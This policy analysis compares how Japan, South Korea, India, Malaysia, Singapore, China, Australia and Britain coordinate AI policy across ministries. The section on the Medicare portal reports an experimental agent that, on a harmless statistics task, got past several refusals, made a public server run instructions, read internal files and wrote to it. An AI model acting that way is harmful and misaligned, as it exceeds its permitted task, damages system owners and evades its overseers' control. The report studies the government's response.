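Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 created an AI headquarters and made every minister a member. According to the government's English translation, Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025), the headquarters drafts a basic plan for AI, the prime minister takes the draft to the cabinet for a decision, and the government must publish the result without delay. The chief cabinet secretary and a minister for AI strategy serve as deputies, and the Cabinet Office handles the headquarters' administrative work.

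The plan sets priorities for the whole government, which makes this a level 8 design, and the lower levels support it. The headquarters may ask any ministry for documents, opinions and explanations, which covers levels 2 and 3. According to the AI Strategic Headquarters' draft amendment to its rules, officials meet in a council under the AI minister that includes national security staff. The prime minister chairs the headquarters and can settle disputes between its members, which covers level 6.

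The headquarters has less power than this structure suggests. It can request cooperation, but the act sets no penalty for ministries or companies that fail to comply. The act requires the government as a whole to take the necessary financial measures and gives the headquarters no fund of its own.

But the statute has already outlasted one prime minister. Shigeru Ishiba chaired the first meeting of the AI Strategic Headquarters on 12 September 2025 (Prime Minister's Office of Japan, *AI Strategic Headquarters*, 2025) and left office the following month. The basic plan still went ahead, and JD Supra's *Post Election Japan* treats it as part of the country's established framework in 2026. With the new legal council, Japan now has two central bodies concerned with AI. Peters remarks that governments with many coordinating devices sometimes need to coordinate the coordinators, and Japan may be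 approaching that point.

#### South Korea

South Korea began with an advisory committee and strengthened it in two steps. A presidential decree of September 2025 gave the committee the added tasks of coordinating ministries and checking their progress. The law firm Shin & Kim (2025) lists the other changes in a Korean-language briefing. Membership rose from 45 to 50, and the ministers of defence, health, environment, labour and small business joined. Each participating ministry also named a vice minister as its AI officer, and those officers now have their own council. According to MLex, the decree let the committee decide on individual ministries' projects as well as on strategy. The committee gained a statutory basis in January 2026.

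It has a plan for the whole government, with 99 tasks and 326 recommendations, so its design reaches level 8. But a list that long probably doesn't amount to a set of priorities. Peters gives the example of Finland, which made each new government choose four or five priorities.

The best evidence for level 5 comes from a copyright dispute in which the science ministry wanted material for training AI and the culture ministry wanted to protect creators. After a public meeting with industry and creators' associations in January 2026, the two ministries and the committee met at ministerial level on 26 February. They agreed on four tasks to work on but did not settle the dispute.

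In November the committee tried something closer to level 7. Legislators and ministries had proposed 477 bills mentioning AI since the current National Assembly opened in 2024, compared with 170 in the whole previous four-year term. According to the Korean-language newspaper OhmyNews, the committee adopted a framework under which ministries should first consider amending the AI Basic Act or another existing law, and draft a new one only if an amendment isn't enough. Defence and national security are exceptions because the Basic Act does not cover them. The committee will check whether ministries comply. Members of the assembly can still introduce any bills they like, so the framework will only partly reduce the number of AI bills.

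The president seems to give the committee little attention. The November meeting was only the full committee's third since September 2025, and Ha presided rather than the president. Subcommittees had met about 300 times in roughly the first nine months. At the November meeting, the finance minister, Lee Hyoung-il, asked the committee to strengthen coordination in fields where ministries have to work together, such as robotics.

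#### India

India built its inter-ministerial AI group around a line ministry. In early 2026 the IT ministry planned an "AI Governance Group", according to the Press Information Bureau. By April this had become the AI Governance and Economic Group, with added duties on jobs. Business Standard's *Govt forms high-level inter-ministerial body to steer AI governance plan* reports that the group will sort uses of AI into "deploy", "pilot" and "defer", partly according to how well workers could adjust.

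India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, chairs the country's AI governance group, and his deputy is vice chair. The IT ministry's top civil servant convenes the group's meetings and heads the expert committee that advises it. NDTV Profit's *Govt Sets Up High-Level AI Governance Group to Steer Policy, Jobs Impact* lists senior officials for telecommunications, economic affairs and science among the members, along with the chief economic adviser and a representative of the national security secretariat. It lists no one from the labour ministry, though the list may be incomplete.

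This arrangement can reach level 5. The officials who matter meet together, and a ministry that knows the subject prepares the papers, which a small office under the prime minister might do less well. Level 6 is harder to reach. If the IT and finance ministries disagree over AI, the chair is a party to the dispute and has no authority over the other side. The dispute would have to go to the prime minister or the cabinet, as it would have before the group existed.

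The group's output also depends on the ministry's pace. Business Standard's *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies, tech oversight* reports that the group plans a legal framework with clear boundaries for AI products. On 8 October Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within a month. It had not appeared by 6 December, when the ministry attributed the delay to developments in advanced models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026). That explanation is reasonable given the pace of AI development in 2026, and one late paper is weak evidence of how well the ministries cooperate.

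#### Malaysia

Malaysia's coordinating body is the least like a traditional cabinet office. In July 2026 its prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, launched AI Malaysia Berhad, a limited company under the Ministry of Digital. It replaced the National AI Office, which dated from December 2024 and had developed inside another state-owned company. AI Malaysia is to coordinate ministries, track a national plan with 28 initiatives, write standards and arrange partnerships abroad. The government also made it the national AI security institute.

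AI Malaysia, like the state-owned company proposed for Germany's institute, may have more freedom over pay than a ministry. But it has no seat in cabinet and cannot instruct a ministry. Its own powers put it at about level 3, where it can gather information, ask for comments and report on delays. To go higher, it needs the backing of the prime minister or the digital minister, who is one minister among many. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim's presence at the launch helped, and the company will need his support again when a larger ministry ignores it.

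Like Britain's former technology department, the company will both promote AI and test it for danger. Malaysia plans to have an AI governance bill by the end of 2026, which could separate these roles or give the company firmer powers.

#### Singapore and China

Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, announced the National AI Council in the February 2026 budget speech and said he would chair it. The council oversees "missions" in advanced manufacturing, connectivity, finance and healthcare. Choosing four sectors sets priorities, so the design belongs at level 8. It probably helps that Singapore's government is small and dominated by one party, whose ministers have little reason to use AI against each other. The same council might achieve less in a coalition, where, as Peters points out, rival parties may control the ministries that have to cooperate.

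China has no single office for AI. Communist Party commissions set the direction, chiefly the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, headed by Xi Jinping, and a science and technology commission created in 2023. Below them, the National Development and Reform Commission, the planning agency, coordinates a programme to spread AI through the economy. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology handles industrial policy and technical standards. The Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, polices what AI services tell the public and administers their filing rules. It is also the cyberspace commission's office, so the same officials serve the party's coordinating body and enforce the state's rules.

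The commissions outrank every ministry, so they can arbitrate and set priorities, and by design China belongs at level 8. The ministries also produce common policy. Seven state bodies, including the regulator, the planning agency and the industry ministry, jointly issued the 2023 rules on generative AI, so China has shown at least level 5. Each agency still has its own programme and interests to defend, so China is not at level 9, where outsiders sometimes place it. The commissions publish little about their meetings, so it is hard to know how often they overrule anyone.

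### Have these bodies changed any decisions?

There appears to be no independent evaluation of whether any of the six has changed what ministries decide, and most are too new for one. The closest thing is South Korea's own count, in which 288 of the action plan's 326 items were on schedule in the first quarter of 2026. Asia Business Daily reported that the check began with self-assessments by 31 lead ministries, followed by expert reviews. Ministries have an obvious reason to rate themselves generously. Even an accurate count would show only that ministries were carrying out the plan, which may include much that they already intended to do.

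Individual decisions, such as those in the copyright talks and a smaller one about file formats, are better evidence. In April 2026 the committee agreed with the interior and culture ministries to restrict attachments in hwp, a Korean word-processing format, on government systems, and it is promoting more open formats. Each ministry could have made the change alone, but officials exchange documents across ministries, so the change works much better if all the ministries make it together.

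The committee's new task forces will be easier to judge because each must deliver a defined product by a deadline. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea launches task force against AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that one of them, on cyber resilience, brings together ministries, outside experts and the National Intelligence Service. The task force must look for gaps in the existing response to AI-driven attacks and produce a national strategy by the end of March 2027.

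## How has Australia divided the work?

Until July 2026 Australia had no central office for AI. Ministers dealt with it within their own portfolios, and a line ministry sometimes gathered their views. For example, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources coordinated the government's April 2026 response to a Senate inquiry into AI, consulting other departments, including the prime minister's (Australian Government, *Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence AI Government response*, 2026).

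### Guardrails, an expert body and a plan

Ed Husic, the industry and science minister until May 2025, wanted mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI. Companies that supplied or used AI in high-impact settings would have had to meet basic standards of fairness, accountability and transparency. Henry Fraser, a legal researcher at Queensland University of Technology, writes in an article carried by IDM that the proposal followed two and a half years of consultation, which found existing laws inadequate. A Senate committee came to a similar view in November 2024. According to ArtsHub's *Beacon of hope as Senate releases final report to stop AI theft*, the committee recommended a dedicated law that would cover general-purpose models. Tim Ayres then replaced Husic in a reshuffle, and the government abandoned the guardrails with almost no explanation, according to Fraser.

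The government also spent 15 months and A$200,000 convening an expert body to advise it on AI, and scrapped it in February 2026.

By then it had a National AI Plan, published in late 2025, which focused on investment and skills and left the risks to existing laws on privacy, consumer protection and workplace safety. Fraser points out that this contradicted the government's earlier position. IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan* quotes Niloufer Selvadurai of Macquarie Law School, who welcomed an approach that starts by looking for gaps in the law. It also quotes Rebecca Johnson, an AI ethicist at the University of Sydney, who compared the plan to regulating drones with road rules. Her concern was AI agents, and an incident involving one in 2026 gave her argument some support.

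Because Australia relied on existing laws, each department stayed in charge of the laws it already administered. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources describes this division in *Keep Australians safe*, a chapter of the plan. The Attorney-General's Department consults on copyright, the health department reviews healthcare rules, and the Therapeutic Goods Administration oversees AI in medical devices. Australia still had no AI-specific law in July 2026, as Chen noted.

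The plan created one new body, the Australian AI Safety Institute (Australian AISI), inside the industry department. iTnews' *Labor bets on agency to monitor AI companies* reported that the government intended it to be an industry watchdog as well as a technical assessor, but it became an adviser without statutory powers. Its budget is A$29.9 million over four years, or about A$7.5 million a year. UK AISI's basic allocation is more than ten times as large.

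The Australian AISI had nonetheless begun testing frontier models by July 2026, according to the Australian Government's *AI Consumer safety priorities*, a joint release by six ministers and assistant ministers. It had also started research with CSIRO, the national science agency, on making AI systems behave as intended. Its first publication, in August, was a study of what can go wrong when AI agents from different organisations interact. The industry department had commissioned the study from the Gradient Institute, according to GovTech Review's *Government report explores risks and controls for AI agents* (2026).

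### The Office of AI

In his speech *AI in Australia's interests*, given at the University of Sydney on 15 July 2026, Albanese described the government's approach until then as "issue-by-issue, sector by sector". He called this natural, since AI touches every minister's work, but said it now needed coordination. The Office of AI opened in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet the same day.

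There were political reasons too. *We are walking and chewing gum at the same time* (Middleton, 2026) describes state governments competing for investment and technology companies complaining that policy was incoherent. Inside the governing Labor Party, some wanted to offer AI companies legal exemptions, while others wanted severe restrictions on the technology. An industry minister would have struggled to settle that argument. Albanese stepped in shortly before the party's national conference.

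According to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Office of AI*, the office coordinates agencies as they design the Australian AI Standards and turn them into law, and brings together the AI work of different ministers. It must also "unlock AI training in Australia", which means persuading developers to build models there. The office therefore helps write the rules for companies that the government hopes to attract. It works closely with Ayres, the assistant minister Andrew Charlton and the industry department, which kept the safety institute.

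The standards were at first mainly about data centres and copyright. Albanese promised to legally require the next generation of large data centres to underwrite new power supply, put at least as much energy into the grid as they use, and pay for any extra water infrastructure. He also promised that artists would control the use and price of their work in AI training. In the speech, he proposed no duty to let anyone test a model or to report an incident.

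The office cannot settle the data centre rules within the federal government alone, because the states share responsibility for energy, water and the location of buildings. Albanese planned to seek the state leaders' agreement in August.

The government's timetable for a bill has shifted slightly. In July it aimed to bring one to parliament early in 2027. By October it hoped to introduce the bill by the end of 2026 and pass it early in 2027, according to UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies*. In November Information Age, published by the Australian Computer Society, reported that the bill was again expected in 2027, with further details by the end of 2026.

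Sue Keay, who directs the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, hoped the office's place in the prime minister's department might help secure money from the Treasury, Information Age reported in July. Fraser found it unclear what resources or powers the office would have.

### Which minister has which subject

The new office did not take subjects away from ministers. Some subjects, such as cyber security, already had more than one minister. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, leads the national cyber security strategy, and the Australian Government's *Securing our future* (2026) announced the strategy's next stage. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), an intelligence agency that answers to the defence minister, Richard Marles, is responsible for much of the technical work. The two ministers presented ASD's annual threat report together in the Australian Government's *Annual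 Cyber Threat Report highlights persistent threat* (2025).

| Subject | Minister | Main work on AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of advanced models | Industry and innovation (Tim Ayres), with Andrew Charlton | Australian AISI; joint work with the Office of AI | Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet |
| Cyber security | Home affairs and cyber security (Tony Burke) | National strategy; National Cyber Security Coordinator | Australian Government |
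| Defence | Defence (Richard Marles, also deputy prime minister) | AI in defence and, with home affairs, national security | Albanese |
| Jobs | Employment and workplace relations (Amanda Rishworth) | Talks with employers and unions | Australian Government |
| Productivity | Treasurer | AI's part in the productivity agenda | Albanese |
| Copyright | Attorney-General (Michelle Rowland) | Consultation on the use of works in training | Albanese |
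| Data centres and energy | Climate change and energy | Work with states and energy market bodies; the Office of AI coordinates the standards | Albanese |
| Children online | Communications (Anika Wells) | Digital duty of care for online services; risks of chatbots | Albanese |
| Government's own use | Finance (Katy Gallagher) | Oversight committee for departments' use of AI, with the Digital Transformation Agency | iTnews |

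Responsibility for the government's own use of AI is more scattered than the table shows. The home affairs department sets security rules for the technology that agencies buy, and the Attorney-General is developing a framework for automated decisions by federal agencies. Middleton adds that every department has its own chief AI officer.

### An agent in the Medicare portal

When Albanese gave the July speech, an OpenAI agent had already broken into a government website, and nobody in the Australian government knew.

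OpenAI was using an experimental model that lacked the full safeguards of its public products for internal training and evaluation. The model had the harmless task of finding out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026).

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which the government tabled in parliament on 23 November. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a statistics portal that the agency Services Australia runs for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The agent found that it could use the public reporting page, without an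 account or password, to make the portal's server carry out instructions. It read parts of internal program files and settings, got a list of files, and wrote a small test file to the server.

OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. The portal was an old system that held aggregated statistics, and ministers called the impact minor.

OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August, in a review of billions of agent runs. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported that the company began the review after its models attacked the software platform Hugging Face and others. Marles met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, early in September. Head Topics' *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack* reported that the company did not formally notify the government until a week later. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed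 an address that Services Australia keeps for tip-offs from the public.

Services Australia's security staff found the email the next afternoon. On 15 September they confirmed the vulnerability, rated the impact as low, informed ASD and took the portal offline. Advisers to Gallagher, who is also minister for government services, heard about it on 17 September.

The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the Australian AISI all heard on Saturday 19 September, nine days after the email. That afternoon someone in Gallagher's office had texted Services Australia's head of information security to ask whether the agency had involved the institute. The agency had not, because staff had concentrated on verifying the flaw and containing the damage. Gallagher's office suggested contacting the institute on Monday, "as we will get asked when they were advised".

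Ninety-two days passed between the break-in and the message to the prime minister's office. OpenAI took up to 54 days to record the incident and at least 29 more to report it. The government took only nine days, but it could have acted faster without a new law. Services Australia's staff treated the incident as an ordinary software flaw, and their low rating was reasonable for the data involved. It was more worrying that a model had worked around several refusals. The institute was best placed to ask why, but nobody seems to have been responsible for telling it.

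Albanese made the incident public on 24 September. The agent had also used three other health and crime statistics sites, two of them run by states. Marles said those interactions appeared entirely normal and involved only public information. That sounds a little too reassuring in light of the later documents, because one of the three sites belonged to the health institute whose non-public data the agent had tried to reach.

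### The Rapid Review

The same day, the prime minister's department began a review of how the government prepares for and responds to such incidents. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Terms of Reference* asked for recommendations on five matters:

- when and how to report AI-driven cyber incidents and vulnerabilities
- who in government does what, and who must tell whom
- what AI companies must disclose, and how they should cooperate
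- whether existing offences and penalties are adequate
- how to protect departments' own systems

ASD, the cyber security coordinator, the Australian AISI and Services Australia took part in the review, so Services Australia was helping to review its own response. The Office of AI also took part, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). On 10 November the government published 18 recommendations and accepted them all. It withheld the report itself, so outsiders cannot tell how the reviewers judged the nine days. Albanese suggested the reason for withholding it was national security.

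Many of the recommendations commit the government to little. The third is that the government "consider" mandatory reporting, within a set time, of misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents involving agents. EconoTimes points out that this recommendation creates no duty and has no start date. The fourth is for officials to explore limits on how authorities may use what a company discloses about an incident or vulnerability, so that companies have less reason to stay silent. Another is for officials to consider criminal penalties for extreme breaches of regulation, and a separate offence of failing to take reasonable steps to prevent a model from doing harm.

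Other recommendations are that government agencies should train staff in AI, strengthen basic defences and make fewer systems reachable from the internet. Those responsible for national crisis plans must report by the end of 2026 on how AI could change the hazards they plan for. Head Topics reports that the government will also clarify when agencies must report a vulnerability and to whom. Of the recommendations, this one most closely relates to what went wrong in September.

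The government had already started some repairs. At the end of September it ordered every department to check its older computer systems and report to the Department of Home Affairs, according to CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack*. iTnews gives the deadline as March 2027.

Nobody seems to have taken charge of establishing whether a crime occurred. In September Albanese promised urgent advice on whether to refer the matter to the Australian Federal Police. In early November the police said they had not received a formal report of a crime or opened an investigation. It is still unclear whether the agent's actions broke any Australian law, according to an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News.

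### Six proposed duties

Also on 10 November, Albanese, Marles, Burke and Ayres announced that the Australian AI Standards would include mandatory protections for frontier AI. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), an analysis by an Australian law firm, lists what companies would have to do:

1. Maintain security controls throughout development and deployment.
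2. Identify and manage serious risks from their models.
3. Allow independent evaluation of their models.
4. Notify the government rapidly of incidents.
5. Maintain and publish safety and security frameworks.
6. Respond to updated standards and rules as the technology changes.

A new "targeted regulator" would enforce these duties with significant penalties, and the institute would supply technical expertise. The duties would apply to every frontier AI company that wants to operate in Australia. As described so far, they would not require a company to get approval before releasing a model, as a licensing scheme would.

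The government has yet to define a frontier AI company. It could base the definition on computing power, a model's capability or a company's revenue, and each would cover different firms. It has not said what counts as a serious risk or an incident, or whether "rapidly" means hours or weeks. The size of the penalties, and whether directors would be personally liable, are also open. Piper Alderman expects it to be hard to give evaluators enough access while protecting companies' confidential information.

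It is also unclear who would evaluate the models. Information Age reported that the institute would assess them, whereas Head Topics reported that the regulator would be able to. The ministers' joint statement, as quoted by iTnews, is consistent with both reports. The difference matters because a developer may be less open with an institute that shares its findings with an enforcer, and because it affects how large the institute must become. None of these accounts names the minister who would be responsible for the regulator.

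Parliament's Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence made 46 recommendations in its final report, which Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) summarises. The committee wants evaluators to work inside AI companies with "employee-like access" to their systems and activities. Companies that train models abroad might meet this requirement through safety institutes in other countries. That would suit Australia, whose institute could hardly keep staff inside every developer, but it would depend on foreign governments being willing to share. The committee also wants a standing parliamentary committee on AI and a licence for large data centres, though it leaves open who would issue the licences.

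### Who sets the priorities?

In July, a week after Albanese's speech, the six ministers and assistant ministers issued their joint release with five AI safety priorities. The communications minister was to lead on the duty of care, the Attorney-General on privacy and automated decisions, the employment minister on workplaces and an assistant minister on consumer law. Fraser objected that nobody had explained how the priorities fitted together or who would make sure they did. Most of the priorities also predated the release. The government had promised the duty of care in late 2024, and a royal commission had recommended rules for automated decisions in 2023. The Treasury had reported in October 2025 that consumer law was basically adequate for dealing with AI.

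Events in September supported Fraser's criticism. Each minister had a list of tasks, but the Australian AISI still learned of a major AI incident through a chain of improvised messages. Albanese had announced national standards for AI, a goal near the top of Metcalfe's scale of coordination, while agencies were failing at the second level, keeping each other informed.

The government did better after that. The prime minister's department produced its recommendations in less than seven weeks, and Cabinet agreed to the new rules on the morning of the announcement, according to Head Topics. Albanese could evidently set a priority and get several ministries to act on it. However, independent evaluation and incident reporting were not among July's five priorities. They became top priorities after a foreign company's agent broke into a government server.

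It is unclear how much the Office of AI contributed to this. Its parent department led the review, but each of the six duties also matches a recommendation the parliamentary committee had sent to Albanese on 12 October. A more experienced office might have found the gap in reporting before September, but this one was two months old when OpenAI's email arrived, and its main task was to design standards.

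Fraser also asked for a better-funded institute with a clearer relationship to the Office of AI. The Rapid Review asked the institute to consider what capacity it needs for research and evaluation, and the committee recommended more funding, but the government has to provide the money.

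## What happened when Britain moved AI policy to the centre?

In July 2026 Britain went further than Australia by abolishing DSIT, the ministry that had run AI policy, and moving both the policy and UK AISI to the centre of government. Many of the same officials have done much the same work under both arrangements, so the two can be compared. The comparison is rough because Britain changed its prime minister at the same time and AI advanced quickly over the following months.

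### The technology department, 2023–26

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, created DSIT in February 2023. It took over science from the business department and digital policy from the culture department. Dunlop considers this a rare example of a well-planned reorganisation and recalls that businesses and researchers welcomed it.

In July 2024 a new Labour government moved two teams into the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) from the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates other departments. The Government Digital Service builds shared websites and software for departments, and the Incubator for AI develops AI tools for public services. For the next two years one cabinet minister was responsible for AI strategy, for testing frontier models and for helping the government to use AI. Most of DSIT's budget was for other work. Times Higher Education's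 *DSIT’s likely abolition criticised by university and tech leaders* (2026) puts the budget at £13.9 billion for 2025–26, of which £11.5 billion was for the national research funder and European Union programmes.

DSIT's record was mixed. It set up the £500 million Sovereign AI Fund, which invests in British AI companies, and designated zones for building data centres. But it also had a string of interim leaders and sometimes struggled to win cooperation from other departments, according to Computer Weekly's *Will digital government recover from DSIT breakup?*

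The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee found that delays caused by the 2024 transfer, along with shifting priorities, had "hamstrung" the government's plan for digital services (Trendall, 2026, *Abolishing DSIT risks 'overloading' other departments, committee chair warns*). The committee thought the Cabinet Office should have kept the digital service, but that moving it back so late in the parliament was unrealistic.

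### Who received what

Andy Burnham became prime minister on 20 July 2026 and almost immediately announced that DSIT would be abolished. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), a fact sheet dated 22 July, set out where DSIT's functions would go. It also announced an Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, which combines 10 Downing Street with the core of the Cabinet Office. Information on where some teams would go comes from an internal document that DSIT confirmed to Computer Weekly.

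| Function | Before July 2026 | After |
|---|---|---|
| AI strategy | DSIT | AI Taskforce, in the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet |
| Public sector's adoption of AI | DSIT | AI Taskforce and Cabinet Office |
| UK AISI | DSIT | Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet |
| Government Digital Service, including the Incubator for AI | DSIT | Culture department |
| Online safety and telecoms | DSIT | Culture department |
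| Cyber security policy | DSIT | Culture department |
| Research funding and the Intellectual Property Office | DSIT | Business department |
| Sovereign AI Fund | DSIT | Business department, with some control in the Cabinet Office |
| AI minister | Junior minister in DSIT | Attends cabinet; joint post in the Cabinet Office and business department |

Kanishka Narayan, who had been the junior minister for AI since September 2025, kept responsibility for AI and became the first British AI minister to attend cabinet. Jade Leung of UK AISI had already become the prime minister's AI adviser in August 2025, reporting to both the prime minister and the technology secretary, according to 10 Downing Street's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025). The fact sheet nevertheless presents the adviser as part of the new arrangement.

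The AI Taskforce directs the government's AI strategy and leads efforts to get public bodies to use AI. Its chair is Patrick Vallance, a former chief scientific adviser who was science minister until the change. The Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) says the government took lessons from the Covid Vaccines Taskforce, an empowered unit clearly accountable to the prime minister. The AI Taskforce has a more complicated chain of command. Vallance reports to the prime minister, but the taskforce itself reports to Narayan and to the cabinet secretary, Antonia Romeo, the most senior civil servant. It is based with Louise Haigh, the first secretary of state.

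The AI strategy had gone to the centre, though half of Narayan's job was in the business department. Some close observers mistakenly thought that responsibility for AI was moving to that department. ITPro's *AI minister secures cabinet seat as DSIT merged with new business department* reports that this worried Donna Phillips, who chairs the Royal Statistical Society's AI taskforce, but pleased Mark Boost of the cloud computing firm Civo.

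### Should AI have its own department?

The government argued that a separate technology department made little sense because technology isn't a separate sector of the economy. Angela Smith, a Labour peer who explained the changes for the government, said AI needed a "whole-of-government approach from the centre". Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, expected that putting research in the same department as business and trade would make it easier to bring to market.

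Running AI from the centre had independent support, some of it from before the decision. Dunton (2025), in a history of Whitehall reorganisations, quotes Tim Durrant of the Institute for Government on the department that Theresa May created to manage Britain's exit from the European Union. Other departments resented instructions from a new department of equal rank. Durrant concluded that anything affecting the whole of government "needs to be run from the centre". AI seems to affect the whole of government at least as much as Brexit did.

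Dunlop, writing for the same institute, nonetheless called the abolition of DSIT a mistake. DSIT could consider AI together with other technologies, computing infrastructure and the government's own digital strategy, whereas three departments with wider briefs now have to coordinate. Dunlop would have given DSIT more political backing instead. She also doubts that being at the centre of government is enough to change how public bodies work, because the digital service struggled to do that when it was in the Cabinet Office.

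Her most convincing objection is that the centre took charge of public bodies' use of AI while the digital service, which builds the government's software, went to the culture department. The only reason given in the fact sheet is that culture and technology are inseparable. In October an industry taskforce backed by executives at Microsoft, Cisco and BT asked the government to return the service to the centre, according to ITPro's *A big tech taskforce has unveiled a blueprint for UK AI leadership*. The science committee had also preferred to have the service there.

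In a less flattering account of the decision, City AM's *‘Phenomenal waste of time’*, sources said the idea began inside the Cabinet Office. Former DSIT adviser Ben Johnson said officials there had been annoyed since 2024 about losing a central function. Downing Street and DSIT declined to comment. Officials may have wanted their digital service back, but the decision did not return it to the Cabinet Office.

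Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee, saw merit in spreading technology policy across government, but feared that the new departments would be too busy to give it enough attention. The Institute of Directors, an association of business leaders, similarly argued in *After DSIT where does UK tech policy go from here* that a business department has to deal with trade negotiations and industrial disputes, which are usually more urgent than technology policy.

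Others objected mainly to the timing. Ian Hogarth, the chair of UK AISI, wrote that such reorganisations "basically distract departments for a year". The trade bodies techUK and Startup Coalition called the plan the wrong change at the wrong time, and Matt Clifford, who had advised the previous two prime ministers on AI, called it a big mistake.

Some people in the industry thought AI had gained authority. Andy McLean, who runs the UK Semiconductor Centre, welcomed Narayan's promotion as a sign of AI's importance to the government. Before the announcement, Tim Flagg of the trade association UKAI said that a reorganisation might even place AI at the centre of the Cabinet Office, and that the real danger was delay, according to ITPro's *UK tech trade associations hit out amidst reports DSIT could be scrapped*. Dom Hallas of Startup Coalition thought that abolishing DSIT was clearly bad, but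 that Narayan was the minister most likely to make up for it.

### What a reorganisation costs

The Institute for Government's *Creating and dismantling government departments* estimates that a new department costs at least £15 million directly, and up to £34 million more in lost productivity. Dunton explains that the £34 million figure is based on the assumption that a fifth of the staff become 20% less productive for ten months. The department would then lose about 4% of its work over those months, which is much less disruption than the lost year Hogarth predicted.

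The institute estimated the cost of a new policy department or a medium-sized merger, whereas in 2026 Britain divided one department among three and reorganised the centre at the same time, so neither figure fits exactly. Dunlop warns that a reorganisation can cost hundreds of millions of pounds once new computer systems, salary alignment and lost productivity are included. Even the minimum of £15 million is a quarter of UK AISI's basic annual allocation.

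The 2020 merger of the Foreign Office with the international development department gives some idea of the effect on staff. It took more than two years and cost at least £24.7 million, according to the National Audit Office, whose figure excludes disruption and a new finance and personnel system. Annual turnover among senior civil servants rose from 7.6% in the old Foreign Office to 11.7% in the merged department. Part of that increase may reflect the arrival of development staff, who already changed jobs more often.

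Pay has been a persistent problem in earlier reorganisations. Gordon Brown created a department for innovation and universities in 2007 and merged it into another in 2009, before officials had finished aligning its employees' pay and conditions. UK AISI may be especially vulnerable to such delays because it recruits from companies that can hire its staff back at any time.

### The first four months

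The government filled the main posts quickly, largely from DSIT. It named Vallance as the taskforce's chair on 24 July. On 10 August it put Ollie Ilott in charge of the taskforce's officials (Civil Service World, *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce*, 2026). Ilott had been DSIT's interim director general for AI and a founding director of UK AISI. Narayan also stayed on, so AI policy kept more of its leadership than the critics might have expected.

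The change was slower and more confusing for civil servants. Markson (2026), in *Committee chair seeks answers on DSIT breakup*, reports that on 6 August ministers had still not published their portfolios or confirmed which teams would go where. Thousands of civil servants were relying on a list that had appeared in the media. At the end of November, UK AISI's website still described it as part of DSIT, though the page may just have been out of date.

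Nobody appears to have published a count of the staff who left because of the change. According to Raconteur, Hogarth warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganise at random, but that was a prediction. It would also be hard to tell whether people left UK AISI because of the change or for better pay in the private sector.

There is little sign that work stopped. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill continued through its committee stage in the House of Lords in September. It had not become law by 30 November, when the government promised to pass it and to add an amendment committing the government to review whether the bill's rules should cover its own services. The October Budget included more than £700 million for AI. techUK, which had opposed the abolition of DSIT, welcomed much of the package, especially the extra money it had requested for UK AISI.

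On 2 December Narayan announced the first two contracts from a £180 million programme to buy technology from British AI companies, according to the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs*. One company will help the Ministry of Defence run AI across its systems, and the other will try to cut the government's computing costs. Sovereign AI, which runs the programme, had moved to the business department, but the announcement came from the Cabinet Office, the Treasury and the Ministry of Defence. Narayan's joint post probably made this easier.

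It is harder to tell whether the centre improved decisions. When MPs asked in September about the interruption of UK AISI's access to new models, Burnham told them that Narayan's seat had "lifted the level of the conversation" about AI in government. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* reports that on 30 November he admitted he "had to be persuaded" to appoint an AI minister to the cabinet and was now extremely relieved that he had. Prime ministers usually praise their own appointments, so these remarks are limited evidence of better decisions, though fewer prime ministers admit to having had doubts first.

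The events of that weekend are better evidence. UK AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to Burnham warning that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them, though they stressed how uncertain this was. Burnham read parts of the letter to a committee of MPs on the Monday. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* describes his announcements at the same session, which included a push for international agreement on AI safety and a new cabinet committee on AI that he would chair.

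The institute's warning reached the prime minister about as fast as it could have, but the move to the centre may not explain its speed or the attention it got. The institute's adviser Leung had reported directly to the previous prime minister while UK AISI was still in DSIT, and ministers had acted on its Mythos findings in the spring. The surge in AI-assisted cyberattacks by late November, including one on the Department for Work and Pensions, would also probably have made any prime minister pay attention.

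Burnham can use the cabinet committee to settle disputes between ministers, which is the sixth level of Metcalfe's scale, whereas the taskforce can mostly just advise and persuade. He created the committee four months after moving AI to the centre, so the move alone had evidently not given him all the coordination he wanted.

### Who answers to Parliament?

On 8 July 2026 the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, and her department's top official answered 105 questions from the science committee in a single session. Burnham removed her from the government twelve days later.

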